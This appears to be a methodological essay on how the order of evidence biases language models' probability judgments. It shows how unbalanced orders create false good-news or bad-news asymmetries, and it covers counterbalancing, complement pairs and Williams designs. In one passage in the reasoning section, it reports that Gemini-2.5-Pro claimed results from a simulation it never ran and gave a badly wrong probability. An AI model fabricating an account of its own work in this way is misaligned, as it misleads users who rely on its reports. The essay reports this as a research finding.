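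A loss of 0.02 bits is negligible for forecasting, but it can conceal errors that matter when measuring bias. Log loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so moderate errors add little to it. By a rough calculation, a discounted filter with γ = 0.94 would also lose about 0.02 bits after 256 flips of a fixed coin, even though its weights add up to only about 17 flips and most of the sequence would barely affect its estimate. Qwen's low loss is consistent with this kind of discounting but doesn't show that it occurs. On the four reports, the same γ gives 46% after + + − − and 54% after − − + +. An experimenter looking for a valence effect of a few points couldn't ignore that eight-point difference.

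Chlon and colleagues also looked for the source of the order effect. They kept Qwen2.5-7B's weights and the prompt text the same but restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example, so that the position encoding no longer distinguished the first example from the last. The variance between 16 orders of the same data fell by a factor of 21, from 0.0051 to 0.00024. If these are variances of a probability, the standard deviation fell from about 7 percentage points to about 1.5. The loss rose slightly, by 0.020 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The change does not suit every task, however. In a control task where the first example carried special meaning, it raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats, because the model lacked position information it needed.

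Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on random binary sequences, using one of four position encodings or none. Without an encoding, the variance between orders was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is zero apart from rounding. With one, it was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶. They infer that order sensitivity comes from the encoding and not from the architecture. That conclusion is too strong for ordinary chat models, because the small networks pooled information in a way that makes order irrelevant by construction when there is no encoding. A causal mask, by contrast, can favour early tokens even without an encoding. The Qwen experiment is better evidence, because Qwen kept its causal mask and still lost most of its order sensitivity.

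J also depended heavily on the model. In a test with 3,059 factual questions, each accompanied by 3 to 60 pieces of evidence, averaging over orders reduced loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size. J also varied by task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, shuffling eight worked examples changed Qwen's probability for the correct answer by a standard deviation of only 1.6 points.

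The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Falck and colleagues show that models break a rule that every exact Bayesian must follow, and Chlon and colleagues show that breaking it can do little harm. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to incorporate evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others followed a learned heuristic that often did better on the final task. They attribute this to errors in the models' own probabilities, which exact calculation would carry through to the answer. But none of these results gives the direction of an order effect, and an experimenter needs the direction to tell whether the effect would look like good-news or bad-news bias.

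### The same evidence in several orders

*Elicitation Matters* tested the effect of order more directly by showing models the same few points from an unknown curve in different orders. The researchers ranked the points by how much each would reduce the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, then revealed them with the most informative first, the least informative first or in random order. After each point, they recorded the models' accuracy and confidence, calculating confidence from the token probabilities of the numerical answers.

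The Gaussian process, which ignores the order of the points, became steadily more certain. The language models' confidence first fell and then recovered. It reached its lowest level earlier when the informative points came first than when they came last. In another condition, the researchers inserted a point that contradicted the rest, and confidence recovered least when this point came late.

If confidence dips and then recovers, the order effect depends partly on where the sequence stops, which a fixed set of position weights doesn't account for. A test with four signals might detect a dip that has disappeared after ten. But the study measured token confidence, which isn't a degree of belief in an outcome, so it doesn't show how large such a dip would be in a model's judgment of the proposal.

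The broadest audit, *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), covers 18 models that accept both text and images, but gives less detail about each. The researchers asked each model every question in six orders and counted a flip if any answer differed. The table gives the share of questions with a flip for some of the models.

| Model | Evidence passages | Ranked documents | Answer options |
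|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 13% | 8% | 11% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 27B | 34% | 29% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B | 72% | 41% | 79% |
| Mean of all 18 models | 41% | 26% | 36% |

More capable models flipped less often, but every model flipped sometimes. Robustness to one kind of reordering also didn't reliably predict robustness to another. ChatGPT 5.5 had the lowest flip rate of all 18 models when answer options were reordered, but it flipped more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.7 when ranked documents were reordered.

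Some of these flips have nothing to do with order, because models can answer differently when they get the identical prompt twice. To measure this, Paruchuri and colleagues also ran some questions six times in the same order. On a set of medical questions with evidence passages, Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped on 11% of questions without reordering and 20% with it. Gemini-Flash 3 flipped on 15% and 21%. More than half of the flips in this test could therefore be noise. The researchers ran this control only on Gemini models, so the other rates in the table may include a similar share of noise.

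A flip rate can't be converted into a position weight. A tiny shift changes the answer of a model at 51% confidence, while a model at 95% can drop 20 points and still give the same answer. The rate also doesn't show whether early or late passages had the advantage.

### A history of verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports an apparent exception, an effect of context in which position doesn't matter. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals. They judged each item either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 judgments of other items, which were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". These earlier verdicts are not evidence about the new item, so they should have no weight. But they changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of the conditions, and five earlier verdicts had about the same effect as 50.

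Temkit tested position by placing five turns biased towards "no" at the start of a 50-turn conversation, at the end or spread throughout. The other 45 turns had an even mix of verdicts. For two small models reviewing code, GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, the average shifts were 0.36, 0.39 and 0.38 respectively. Temkit concludes that position is irrelevant, but the test couldn't have revealed a position effect because the five biased turns added nothing measurable. In the main experiment, 50 turns with an even mix had already shifted the same two models by 0.30 and 0.45 on the same items, an average of 0.375.

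The same problem affects a result directly relevant to good and bad news. Temkit reports that histories of mostly "no" shifted answers 1.52 times as much as histories of mostly "yes". But over all 12 models, histories with an even mix shifted the score by 0.101, nearly as much as the 0.113 for mostly "no", so most of that shift seems to come from having any history of verdicts. The direction of the shift is also uncertain. Temkit describes a drift towards "no", but in a follow-up that measured the probability of each answer directly, both kinds of history made the two small models more likely to answer "yes" about code.

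Another of Temkit's experiments confounds position with content. Three models judged a batch of items in a single conversation, with the clearly good items first, then the borderline ones and then the clearly bad ones. The rate of "no" rose from 7% to 100% over the batch. Temkit attributes the rise to the models' own accumulating verdicts, but a perfect judge would also have gone from "yes" to "no" because the items got worse.

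### Reasoning and code execution

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, and this can greatly improve their updates. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models everything Bayes' rule requires: a prior over eight invented classes of protein, the exact distribution of each class's properties, and the results of up to six experiments. Models that answered immediately did badly. In a smaller example with four classes, the correct probability of one class was 97%, and Gemma-4-31B gave it 64% without reasoning and 97% with reasoning.

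In a harder version, the likelihoods had no closed formula. In one case, Gemini-2.5-Pro correctly worked out that it needed a simulation, but it reported results from a simulation it hadn't run and assigned 85% probability to a class whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run Python, it ran the simulation and gave 27%.

Filbry and colleagues didn't compare different orders of the same results. Their findings still limit how large an order effect could be in this kind of task, because a model that gives the exact probability in every order has no order effect. This is plausible for Gemma, which calculated a likelihood for each class in its written reasoning and then applied Bayes' rule. Likelihoods have the same product in any order. Gemma could calculate them because the prompt supplied the numbers. If a report only describes the market as "promising", the model has to decide how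 strong that evidence is, and the report's position in the sequence may influence that decision.

Results are more mixed when the evidence is in words. Igoe and colleagues moved one result among neutral ones and found that reasoning reduced the extra weight Qwen3 gave to first place by 0.49 decibans (uncertainty interval 0.01 to 0.96). In a model they had trained with reinforcement learning, the reduction was 0.45, with a much narrower interval. After reasoning, Qwen3 still favoured first place, while the trained model no longer clearly did. Paruchuri and colleagues likewise found that Gemini-Pro 3.1 flipped its answer on 41% of hard medical questions when it could use 1,000 reasoning tokens and on 28% when it could use 24,000.

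*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* reports less encouraging results. Models' beliefs before and after written reasoning were highly correlated, and the reasoning often just justified the belief that the context had already produced. If an early report produced that belief, reasoning may leave the order effect unchanged.

### What to expect from a new model

The best available figures for a single signal come from Igoe and colleagues. For a model at 50%, coming first adds about 6 points to a signal's effect in their classifier, while Claude Opus 5 shows the opposite tendency, worth about 1.6 points. The study of two competing assertions found that models relied more on the later one. Because these results differ in direction, neither primacy nor recency is a safe default assumption.

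As a rough guess, an experimenter might plan for a difference of one to three points per signal in a strong model that reasons before answering, and five to ten points in a small model or one that answers immediately. The five-to-ten-point range fits both the classifier and the 7-point standard deviation of Qwen2.5-7B. The estimate for strong models depends heavily on one model and one task, so it could easily be wrong.

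Even a good estimate for the model being studied may not carry over to a new task. Igoe and colleagues surrounded their signal with neutral results, so nothing in the list contradicted it. With two favourable and two unfavourable reports, the signals contradict each other, and a late contradiction may have an effect that a lone signal in the same position doesn't. The length of the reports and the amount of reasoning can also change the weights. The measurement therefore has to use the same prompt, number of signals and reasoning settings as the study of good and bad news. It also needs repeated runs in an unchanged order, because random variation could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of position.

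## How an unbalanced order produces a false asymmetry

Suppose a model has no valence effect, so the weight it gives each report on the proposal depends only on the report's position. A favourable report in third place then raises the log odds as much as an unfavourable one there would lower them. An experimenter can still appear to find a strong good-news bias in this model if the favourable reports are in the positions that carry more weight. The worked examples in this section are illustrative calculations, not measurements of any real model.

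### From position weights to an asymmetry estimate

If report i has signed strength sᵢ (+0.693 or −0.693) and its position has weight wᵢ, the model's final log odds are

$$L=L_0+\sum_i w_i s_i$$

Let W₊ be the total weight of the positions with favourable reports, and W₋ the total for the unfavourable ones. All the reports are equally strong, so

$$L-L_0=0.693\,(W_+-W_-)$$

An experimenter who doesn't know about the position weights would attribute the same change to α and β, the weights of good and bad news, and write it as 0.693(αn₊ − βn₋).

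The two formulas agree if α is W₊/n₊ and β is W₋/n₋, the average position weight of each kind of report. With n reports on each side, the asymmetry estimate is therefore

$$\alpha-\beta=\frac{W_+-W_-}{n}$$

This is the difference in total position weight, divided by the number of reports on each side. It is zero only if the favourable and unfavourable reports occupy positions with the same total weight. (The examples start from 50%, where L₀ is zero, because a different starting belief can add a bias of its own.)

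With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the four positions have weights of 0.512, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. If the unfavourable reports come first, W₋ is 1.152 and W₊ is 1.8. The final log odds are 0.449, so the model outputs 61%, and good news seems to carry 0.9/0.576 = 1.56 times the weight of bad news. In the complement order, with the favourable reports first, the same model outputs 39%, and bad news seems to carry 1.56 times the weight of good news.

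A single answer of 61% gives only the difference between α and β, which is 0.324. To get their ratio, the experimenter might also ask about the two favourable reports alone. The model's answer would be 78%, which makes α 0.9 and, by subtraction, β 0.576. But the two unfavourable reports alone would move the model's answer to 22%, which is exactly as far from 50% as 78% is. The asymmetry appears only when both kinds of report are in the same prompt and one kind comes after the other.

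The next table adds a model with primacy, whose weights are the same four numbers in reverse: 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. The ratio is the apparent weight of good news relative to bad.

| Order | Recency: final judgment | Recency: ratio | Primacy: final judgment | Primacy: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + − − | 39% | 0.64 | 61% | 1.56 |
| + − + − | 44% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.25 |
| + − − + | 51% | 1.05 | 51% | 1.05 |
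| − + + − | 49% | 0.95 | 49% | 0.95 |
| − + − + | 56% | 1.25 | 44% | 0.80 |
| − − + + | 61% | 1.56 | 39% | 0.64 |

An experimenter who gave both models reports only in the order − − + + would call one an optimist and the other a pessimist, although neither prefers any outcome. Alternating the reports reduces this false asymmetry but doesn't remove it, because one kind of report still comes slightly later on average.

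The false asymmetry grows with block length. If n reports of one kind precede n of the other, the later kind appears to weigh 1/γⁿ times as much. A mild discount of γ = 0.94 produces a ratio of 1.13 with two reports of each kind and 1.86 with ten.

Whether an order is balanced also depends on the shape of the weights. With the U-shaped weights 1.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.2, the order − − + + produces no false asymmetry. The order + − − +, which produces almost none in the table, now raises the model's belief to 64% and makes good news look 1.5 times as heavy as bad news. Igoe and colleagues found a similar pattern in one of the models they trained. The last position they tested raised the model's belief as much as the first, so comparing only those two positions would have shown no effect.

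An unbalanced order can also hide or exaggerate a real bias. Suppose the model with γ = 0.8 favours good news, multiplying each favourable report by 1.2 and each unfavourable one by 0.8. After + + − − it answers 49%, and an experimenter who used only this order would report no asymmetry. After − − + + it answers 70%, and good news seems to weigh 2.3 times as much as bad, although the true ratio is only 1.5.

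### Judgments after each signal

Some experimenters ask for a new probability after every report and compare the upward steps with the downward ones. This seems safer, because each step follows a single report. But when a model discounts old evidence, each step also includes the fading of everything it has read before:

$$L_t-L_{t-1}=s_t-(1-\gamma)L_{t-1}$$

With γ = 0.8 and the order + + − −, the steps are:

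| Report | Log odds before | New report | Fading | Total step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0 | +0.693 | 0 | +0.693 |
| + | 0.693 | +0.693 | −0.139 | +0.555 |
| − | 1.248 | −0.693 | −0.250 | −0.943 |
| − | 0.305 | −0.693 | −0.061 | −0.754 |

The downward steps are on average 1.36 times as large as the upward ones. Fading shrinks the step after the second favourable report and enlarges the steps after both unfavourable ones, but the experimenter attributes the whole of each step to the latest report. An analysis can correct for this by estimating how much of the previous belief carries over at each step, which Coutts estimated at 0.914 for people.

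The four steps add up to −0.449, the same final log odds as before. With equal numbers of good and bad reports, the steps and the final judgment must therefore give more weight to the same kind of news, even though the ratio changes from 1.56 to 1.36. They disagree if the experimenter instead compares the steps with a final judgment from the opposite order, where good news appeared to have more weight.

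The false asymmetry can also reverse within a single order if how the model is asked changes the position weights. Suppose a model shows primacy when it gives one judgment at the end, but recency when it answers after each report. For + + − −, the end judgment is 61%, and good news seems to carry 1.56 times the weight of bad. In the step-by-step judgments, the downward steps look 1.36 times larger than the upward ones, so two experiments that use the same reports in the same order could produce opposite findings.

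Some evidence suggests that the form of the question can have this effect. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) described job candidates with three positive and three negative adjectives, changing only which kind came first. When GPT-4o had to choose between two such candidates in each of 200 pairs, it picked the one with the positive adjectives first in 65.5% of pairs and the other in 31%. When it rated each candidate separately, most pairs got equal scores, but the candidate with the negative adjectives first scored higher in 23% of pairs and lower in only 9.5%. Gemini 1.5 Flash's separate ratings favored the negative-first candidate much more strongly, 59% to 1.5%. These models are old and neither task used step-by-step judgments, but the same descriptions produced opposite order effects in GPT-4o when the question changed.

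### How the imbalance gets in

An unbalanced order usually comes from a convention, such as the familiar "pros, then cons", rather than from an experimenter's decision to put all the good news in the heavier positions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), for example, prompts a model to extract the top three strengths and then the top three weaknesses from a peer review. That layout is sensible for sorting comments into categories, but if someone fed such lists to a second model and asked whether the paper was good, every favourable point would come before every unfavourable one. With six equally strong points and γ = 0.8, a model without any valence effect would answer 30%, and criticism would seem to weigh almost twice as much as praise. A writer who always ends on an encouraging note creates the opposite imbalance.

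Debates have a fixed order too. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) had GPT-3.5 pick the winner between a side arguing for a motion (Pro) and a side arguing against it (Con). With the answer labels A and B, it chose Pro by 389 to 253 when Pro spoke last, and Con by 427 to 215 when Con did. If Pro always spoke last, the model would look biased towards Pro. Part of the advantage may be deserved, since the last speaker can answer what came before. With the labels 1 and −1, GPT-3.5 favoured Con whoever spoke last, but Pro still won 37% of the time when it spoke last and only 11% when Con did. A model can therefore favour both one side and the last speaker, and testing a single order can't separate the two effects.

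The decision to stop collecting evidence can also determine its order. Suppose the proposal's author keeps commissioning reports until one predicts success. Every sequence then ends with its only favourable report. If γ = 0.8 and three unfavourable reports come first, the favourable one has a weight of 1 and the others average 0.65, so good news appears to get 1.54 times as much weight as bad news. A perfect Bayesian could ignore the stopping rule, because it depends only on reports already in the prompt. The rule still affects a model that gives later reports more weight, because it always puts the good news last.

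Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo analyse a separate problem with the same rule in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019). This problem arises even if position has no effect. If someone draws results until the first success, the share of successes is too high on average. With a true success rate of 50%, the expected share is 69%. An experimenter who pools stopped sequences may therefore have to deal with distortions in both the mix of evidence and its order.

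*DRNOISE* (2026) describes an agent's search for information as a process in which the agent's policy picks each query and decides when to stop. If an agent stops as soon as it finds support for its preferred answer, the last item will usually be favourable. But agents don't always stop because of what they have found. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B stopped earlier when given permission to stop, but without regard to the evidence. It also reports that agents given a stated budget stopped at the deadline. So an experimenter has to check the agent's records before assuming that good news came last.

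In *adaptive* tasks, the model's choices determine what it sees next. The slot-machine experiment of Schubert and colleagues is adaptive because the model normally saw results only from the machines it chose. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains what happens when a learner favours options that have done well. An option with a lucky start gets more tries, which bring its average back down towards the true value, but an option with an unlucky start gets few more, so its average stays too low. The model's choices also affect the order of results, because a win tends to lead to more results from the same machine, while a loss may be the last result the model sees from it.

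Choices between machines are also hard to analyse, because researchers have to infer the learning from the choices. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated a Bayesian learner that treated wins and losses alike. Its estimate moved a third of the way towards the first result, a quarter of the way towards the second and a fifth of the way towards the third. When Godara fitted a standard model with constant learning rates, the learner appeared to favour good news about the machines it had chosen. As its steps shrink, a learner switches machines less often, and the constant-rate model could reproduce this only with asymmetric learning rates. The false asymmetry arose even though the learner was shown the results of both machines after every choice.

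A habit of repeating choices has a similar effect. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners with equal rates for good and bad results and a tendency to repeat earlier choices. An analysis that ignored this tendency showed a good-news bias. The same analysis showed a bias in data from 143 people who saw only the results of their own choices, but it disappeared once the model allowed for a habit built up over several choices. Real asymmetry may still exist in other data, since it survived this check in one of two older datasets.

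*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) had language models choose repeatedly between two equally good options. The models almost always started with the option listed first, and early wins then reinforced that choice. The order of the options can therefore lead a model to repeat a choice, and a standard analysis may mistake this repetition for learning more from good news than from bad.

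Search results combine several of these problems. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about fictional worlds. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Nine models adopted the wrong answer more often when the document supporting it came before the one supporting the right answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models got all the evidence in full at the start, they showed a detectable order effect in only one of the ten cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the second version also shuffled the rest of the evidence and didn't require models to open documents.

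The two models made errors for different reasons. When the document supporting the wrong answer came first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted that answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it adopted the wrong answer in 43% of the 142 trials where it left that document unopened. MiniMax M2.5 adopted the wrong answer in 66% of trials even after opening the document supporting the right one. Order affected Claude mainly by changing which documents it read in full. An unopened document gives a model at most the information in its short preview, so an experimenter can't treat the order of the search results as the order of the evidence.

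### Additive effects and interactions

The derivation above assumes that the signals' effects add up, so that no report changes the weight of another. When one report does change another's weight, the effect is called an *interaction*. For example, an early report might cause the model to give later ones less weight. An interaction can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary position weight.

Suppose the model uses the first report as a standard. Later reports that agree with it get a weight of 1.25, and those that disagree get 0.75. The model then ends at 63% after + + − − and at 37% after − − + +, which looks like primacy. Write v for the direction of a report, +1 or −1. The contribution of a later report j, in units of 0.693, is

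$$v_j\,(1+0.25\,v_1v_j)=v_j+0.25\,v_1$$

because vⱼ² is always 1. Each later report adds 0.25 to the weight of the first one and keeps a weight of 1 itself. An additive model with weights of 1.75, 1, 1 and 1 therefore gives the same final judgment for every possible sequence of four equally strong reports. No amount of reordering can separate the two explanations.

Varying the strength of the later reports can distinguish the interaction from the additive model. If those reports are right nine times in ten instead of two times in three, each is 3.17 times as strong. Under the interaction, the first report's weight then rises from 1.75 to 3.38, because the later evidence it distorts is stronger. In the additive model, its weight stays at 1.75.

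The direction of an order effect doesn't reveal its cause either. Psychologists often link primacy to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view, and this bias produces the primacy in the example above. But the mathematical model of confirmation bias in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) predicts recency over most of its range, including when two opinions of one kind come before two of another.

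Another candidate is the *contrast effect* proposed by the psychologists Hogarth and Einhorn. According to *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993), negative information lowers a person's belief more, and positive information raises it less, the higher the belief already is. The step-by-step table shows the same pattern, although its model only discounts old evidence and has no interaction between signals. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* found stronger recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as Hogarth and Einhorn's theory predicts. Discounting predicts this too, because with γ = 0.8, reversing the order of a favourable and an equally strong unfavourable report changes the final log odds by 0.4 times the strength of either.

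Consistent evidence is a better test, because the contrast theory predicts no order effect when all the information points the same way. For example, two favourable reports might come from authors who are right two times in three and nine times in ten. With γ = 0.8, the model ends at 94% if the more reliable author's report comes last and at 92% if it comes first.

An asymmetry estimate depends most on whether the interaction treats good and bad news alike. The interaction based on the first report does, so its effects on an order and on the complement order are equal and opposite. Suppose instead that favourable reports count for half once the model has read an unfavourable one, while unfavourable reports always count in full. The model answers 50% after + + − − and 33% after − − + +. Averaging the two in log odds gives 41%, and averaging all six orders gives 39%. Bad news does have more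 influence on this model, but the size of the estimated asymmetry depends on which orders the experimenter includes.

Real models depart from additivity. In the paired-results test of Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was off by 1.55 decibans and Qwen3 by 2.87 even with reasoning. Steady discounting would leave almost no gap in this test, because averaging over the two orders cancels its effect. Claude's gap is about half the weight of one report on the proposal, which is too large to ignore when the valence effect may be no bigger.

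## Choosing the order of the signals

An experimenter who writes the prompts can order the reports in a way that removes most of the false asymmetry before analysis. Several plausible orders fail because they cancel the position weights only when those weights have a particular shape. The numbers below are again illustrative calculations for two favourable and two unfavourable reports on the proposal, unless they are attributed to a named study.

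### Signals that can change places

The first step is to make sure the reports can appear in any order without changing the task. Chlon and colleagues recommend averaging only over orders that meet this condition, which rules out dated reports and reports that refer to earlier ones. The prompt should mention that the outcome is fixed, that the reports have separate authors, that there were always going to be four of them, and that their order was drawn at random. The model may still weigh some positions more heavily than others, but it will have no good reason to. Labels such as "Report 1" can suggest a ranking, so authors' names are safer, as long as the same name doesn't always come first.

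The reports also have to be equally strong. For one-line reports, the experimenter can just state that every author is right two times in three. For longer texts, the experimenter can write two versions of each report that differ only in the verdict and the words that depend on it, and use both equally often.

Adjusting the texts until the model responds equally to good and bad ones would remove the valence effect along with any accidental difference in wording. If the texts need calibrating on the model itself, the experimenter should use a version of the task that gives the model no reason to prefer success.

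### Why a single order isn't enough

Alternating the reports, as in + − + −, reduces the false asymmetry but doesn't remove it. The order + − − + looks better because it cancels any straight-line trend in the position weights, whether the trend favours early or late reports. For example, if the weights are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, the favourable and unfavourable reports each have a total weight of 1.7.

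The order good, bad, bad, good still fails when the weights are U-shaped. If the four signals have weights of 1, 0.6, 0.6 and 1, good news appears to have 2/1.2 = 1.67 times the weight of bad news, and a model with no valence effect answers 64%.

Longer sequences can balance more patterns of position weights. With eight reports, the order + − − + − + + − balances every straight-line trend and every symmetrical U-shape. But no single order works for all possible weights, because one kind of report has to come first, and that kind gets more total weight if the model favors the first position alone.

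### Reversals and complements

A common remedy is to run the same reports again in reverse order. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* did this by putting the supporting half of the evidence first and then last. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) presented evidence from a trial over three rounds, with the signals that most favoured conviction first in one condition and the order reversed in the other. Reversal is useful for telling different updating rules apart, which was that paper's aim, but it is weaker for isolating a valence effect because the evidence in the middle round stays in the middle.

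Reversing the order swaps early and late positions, which cancels any simple preference for one end but not a preference for both ends over the middle. The order + − − + is the same backwards, so good news keeps its 1.67. With three good and three bad reports, the reverse of + − − + − + is + − + − − +, which is a different order but still has good news at both ends.

The complement order solves this problem by replacing every favourable report with an unfavourable one and vice versa, so + − − + becomes − + + −. With the U-shaped weights, the model answers 64% to the first and 36% to the second, which average 50%. The reversal and the complement are easy to confuse because they are identical for four of the six possible orders of two favourable and two unfavourable reports. They differ only for + − − + and − + + −.

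To see why a complement pair works, suppose the model also has a real valence effect and multiplies favourable reports by α and unfavourable ones by β. As before, W₊ and W₋ are the total weights of the positions that hold each kind of report in the first order. In the complement order, these totals change places. If L₀ is the log odds before any report, the two final judgments are

$$L_1=L_0+0.693\,(\alpha W_+-\beta W_-),\qquad L_2=L_0+0.693\,(\alpha W_--\beta W_+)$$

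and their average is

$$\frac{L_1+L_2}{2}=L_0+0.693\,(\alpha-\beta)\,\frac{W_++W_-}{2}$$

Averaging the answers to the two orders in log odds removes the difference between W₊ and W₋. For example, a model with γ = 0.8, α = 1.2 and β = 0.8 answers 49% after + + − − and 70% after − − + +. The average is 60%, which correctly indicates a good-news effect. Without discounting, the answer would be 64%. The average is lower because the four weights add up to 2.95 instead of 4, so the pair gives the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

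The method works whatever rule the model uses to combine the reports, even if their effects aren't additive. If a model starts at 50% and treats reports of success and failure alike, replacing every report with its opposite must turn an answer of 70% into 30%. If the two answers don't average 50%, the model treats the two kinds of report differently or didn't start at 50%.

The average across the two orders has to be in log odds. Suppose a model starts at 80% and has no valence effect, but the order of the reports moves its log odds up or down by 1. It answers 92% in one order and 60% in the other. Averaging the percentages gives 76%, which looks like a slight bad-news bias, while averaging the log odds gives the original 80%.

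*Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (Li and Ding, 2026) demonstrates this kind of error with a simulated AI judge that accepted or rejected items from two groups. The groups had the same average quality, but quality varied more in one of them. Averaging the acceptance rates favoured the more varied group in 83% of experiments with 30 batches and 98% of those with 150. Randomizing the order didn't help, and more data made the wrong answer look more certain.

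An average can also hide a failure to weigh the evidence at all. A model that answers 90% in one order and 10% in the complement has the same average as a model that answers 50% both times. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found a similar problem with answer options. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas and swapped the labels A and B in half of the trials. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials with each labelling, so its averaged preference was 50%, as if it were undecided. It favoured the same letter under both labellings on 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription client, and on 22% in a setting that allowed reasoning. An experimenter should therefore report the difference between the two orders as well as their average.

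### Every order or a random sample

With n reports on each side, there are (2n)!/(n!)² possible orders. The next table gives this number and the typical error (one standard deviation) from choosing orders at random. The errors are for a model with γ = 0.8, no valence effect and a correct answer of 50%.

| Reports on each side | Possible orders | Complement pairs | Error with one random order | Error with ten random orders |
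|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 points | 2.3 points |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 11 points | 3.4 points |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 13 points | 4.3 points |

Two good and two bad reports can be arranged in only six orders, so it is practical to run them all. If some interaction between reports affects good news more than bad, the size of the asymmetry depends on the order, and running all six shows how much it varies, which a single complement pair can't. With four reports of each kind, there are 70 orders, which may be too many prompts to run for every proposal.

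*Full randomization* makes every order equally likely. It removes the false asymmetry on average, but a small sample can easily be unbalanced. In ten random orders, there is a 34% chance that the last report is favourable at least seven times or at most three times. Such an imbalance could produce an error as large as the valence effect the experimenter is looking for.

The experimenter also has to draw a new order for each proposal. Li and Ding include this requirement in their analysis because results from a single reused random order depend on that order. With two reports on each side, using one order for 500 proposals gives a typical error of 7 points, the same as for a single proposal. Drawing a separate order for each of the 500 reduces the error to about 0.3 points.

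*Restricted randomization* draws only from orders, or sets of orders, that meet some condition. The most useful version draws one order at random and adds its complement. The two prompts together are balanced however unusual the order is, and drawing a new pair for each proposal covers many patterns across the experiment. With four reports on each side, five such pairs require ten prompts and avoid the 4.3-point error in the table.

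Other restrictions are harmless if they treat both kinds of report alike. For example, if a rule against three reports of the same kind in a row excludes an order, it also excludes the same order with good and bad news swapped. But requiring the last report to be good news brings back the original problem of confounding order with the kind of news.

### Latin squares and Williams designs

So far, reports have differed only in whether they were favourable. Real reports also differ in style and detail, and eight distinct texts can be arranged in 40,320 orders. A *Latin square* is a balanced set of as many orders as there are texts, here eight, in which each text appears once in every position.

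The simplest Latin square is a rotation, in which the first text moves to the end each time. Samanta and colleagues rotated the answer options this way in BayesBench. They show that rotation exactly cancels position bias if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability. For K options, this takes K prompts instead of the K! needed to use every arrangement.

Rotating the order of the texts leaves each one with almost the same neighbours. *Balanced Latin Square Generator*, a web page with a tool for building these squares, gives the example of the orders ABC, CAB and BCA, in which B comes straight after A in two of the three. If one text changes how the model reads the next, the experimenter can't separate that effect from the effects of the texts themselves.

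A *Williams design* also has each text come directly after every other text equally often over the whole set of sequences. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) deals with experiments in which researchers apply several treatments in succession to the same material, so one treatment can affect the result of the next. Williams showed that n treatments need n sequences if n is even and 2n if n is odd.

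For an even number of texts, the first row zigzags between the two ends of the list: first, second, last, third, second to last, and so on. Each new row replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet, and the last letter with A. In this comparison, A and B are the favourable reports:

| Prompt | Rotation | Pattern | Williams design | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C D | + + − − | A B D C | + + − − |
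| 2 | B C D A | + − − + | B C A D | + − + − |
| 3 | C D A B | − − + + | C D B A | − − + + |
| 4 | D A B C | − + + − | D A C B | − + − + |

Each design consists of two complement pairs, so both cancel position weights that apply equally to all texts. In the rotation, B directly follows A in three of the four prompts, and A never directly follows B. In the Williams design, each of these two sequences occurs once.

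Equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts always give an even total, so the longer design is necessary only if the experimenter makes the total odd, for example by adding one neutral report. In that case, the code in the CBU statistics Wiki's *FAQ/CounterBalancing* adds a reversed copy of every row. In R, the function that Sailer documents in *williams* generates the whole design.

There is some evidence that a language model's verdict on one item affects its verdict on the next. Li and Ding had three models accept or reject 30 research proposals in a single context, using 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals directly after a rejection and 66.6% directly after an acceptance. The other two models showed the same tendency. These models judged each proposal before moving to the next, so the effect may be weaker when a model reads all the reports and answers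 once.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, identify another weakness of rotation. Option A may do better when it comes before B, B when it comes before C, and C when it comes before A. Every rotation of ABC keeps this circular order, so averaging over rotations can't remove the effect. Reversing the list reverses the circular order, and a Williams design with an even number of options contains the reverse of each of its rows.

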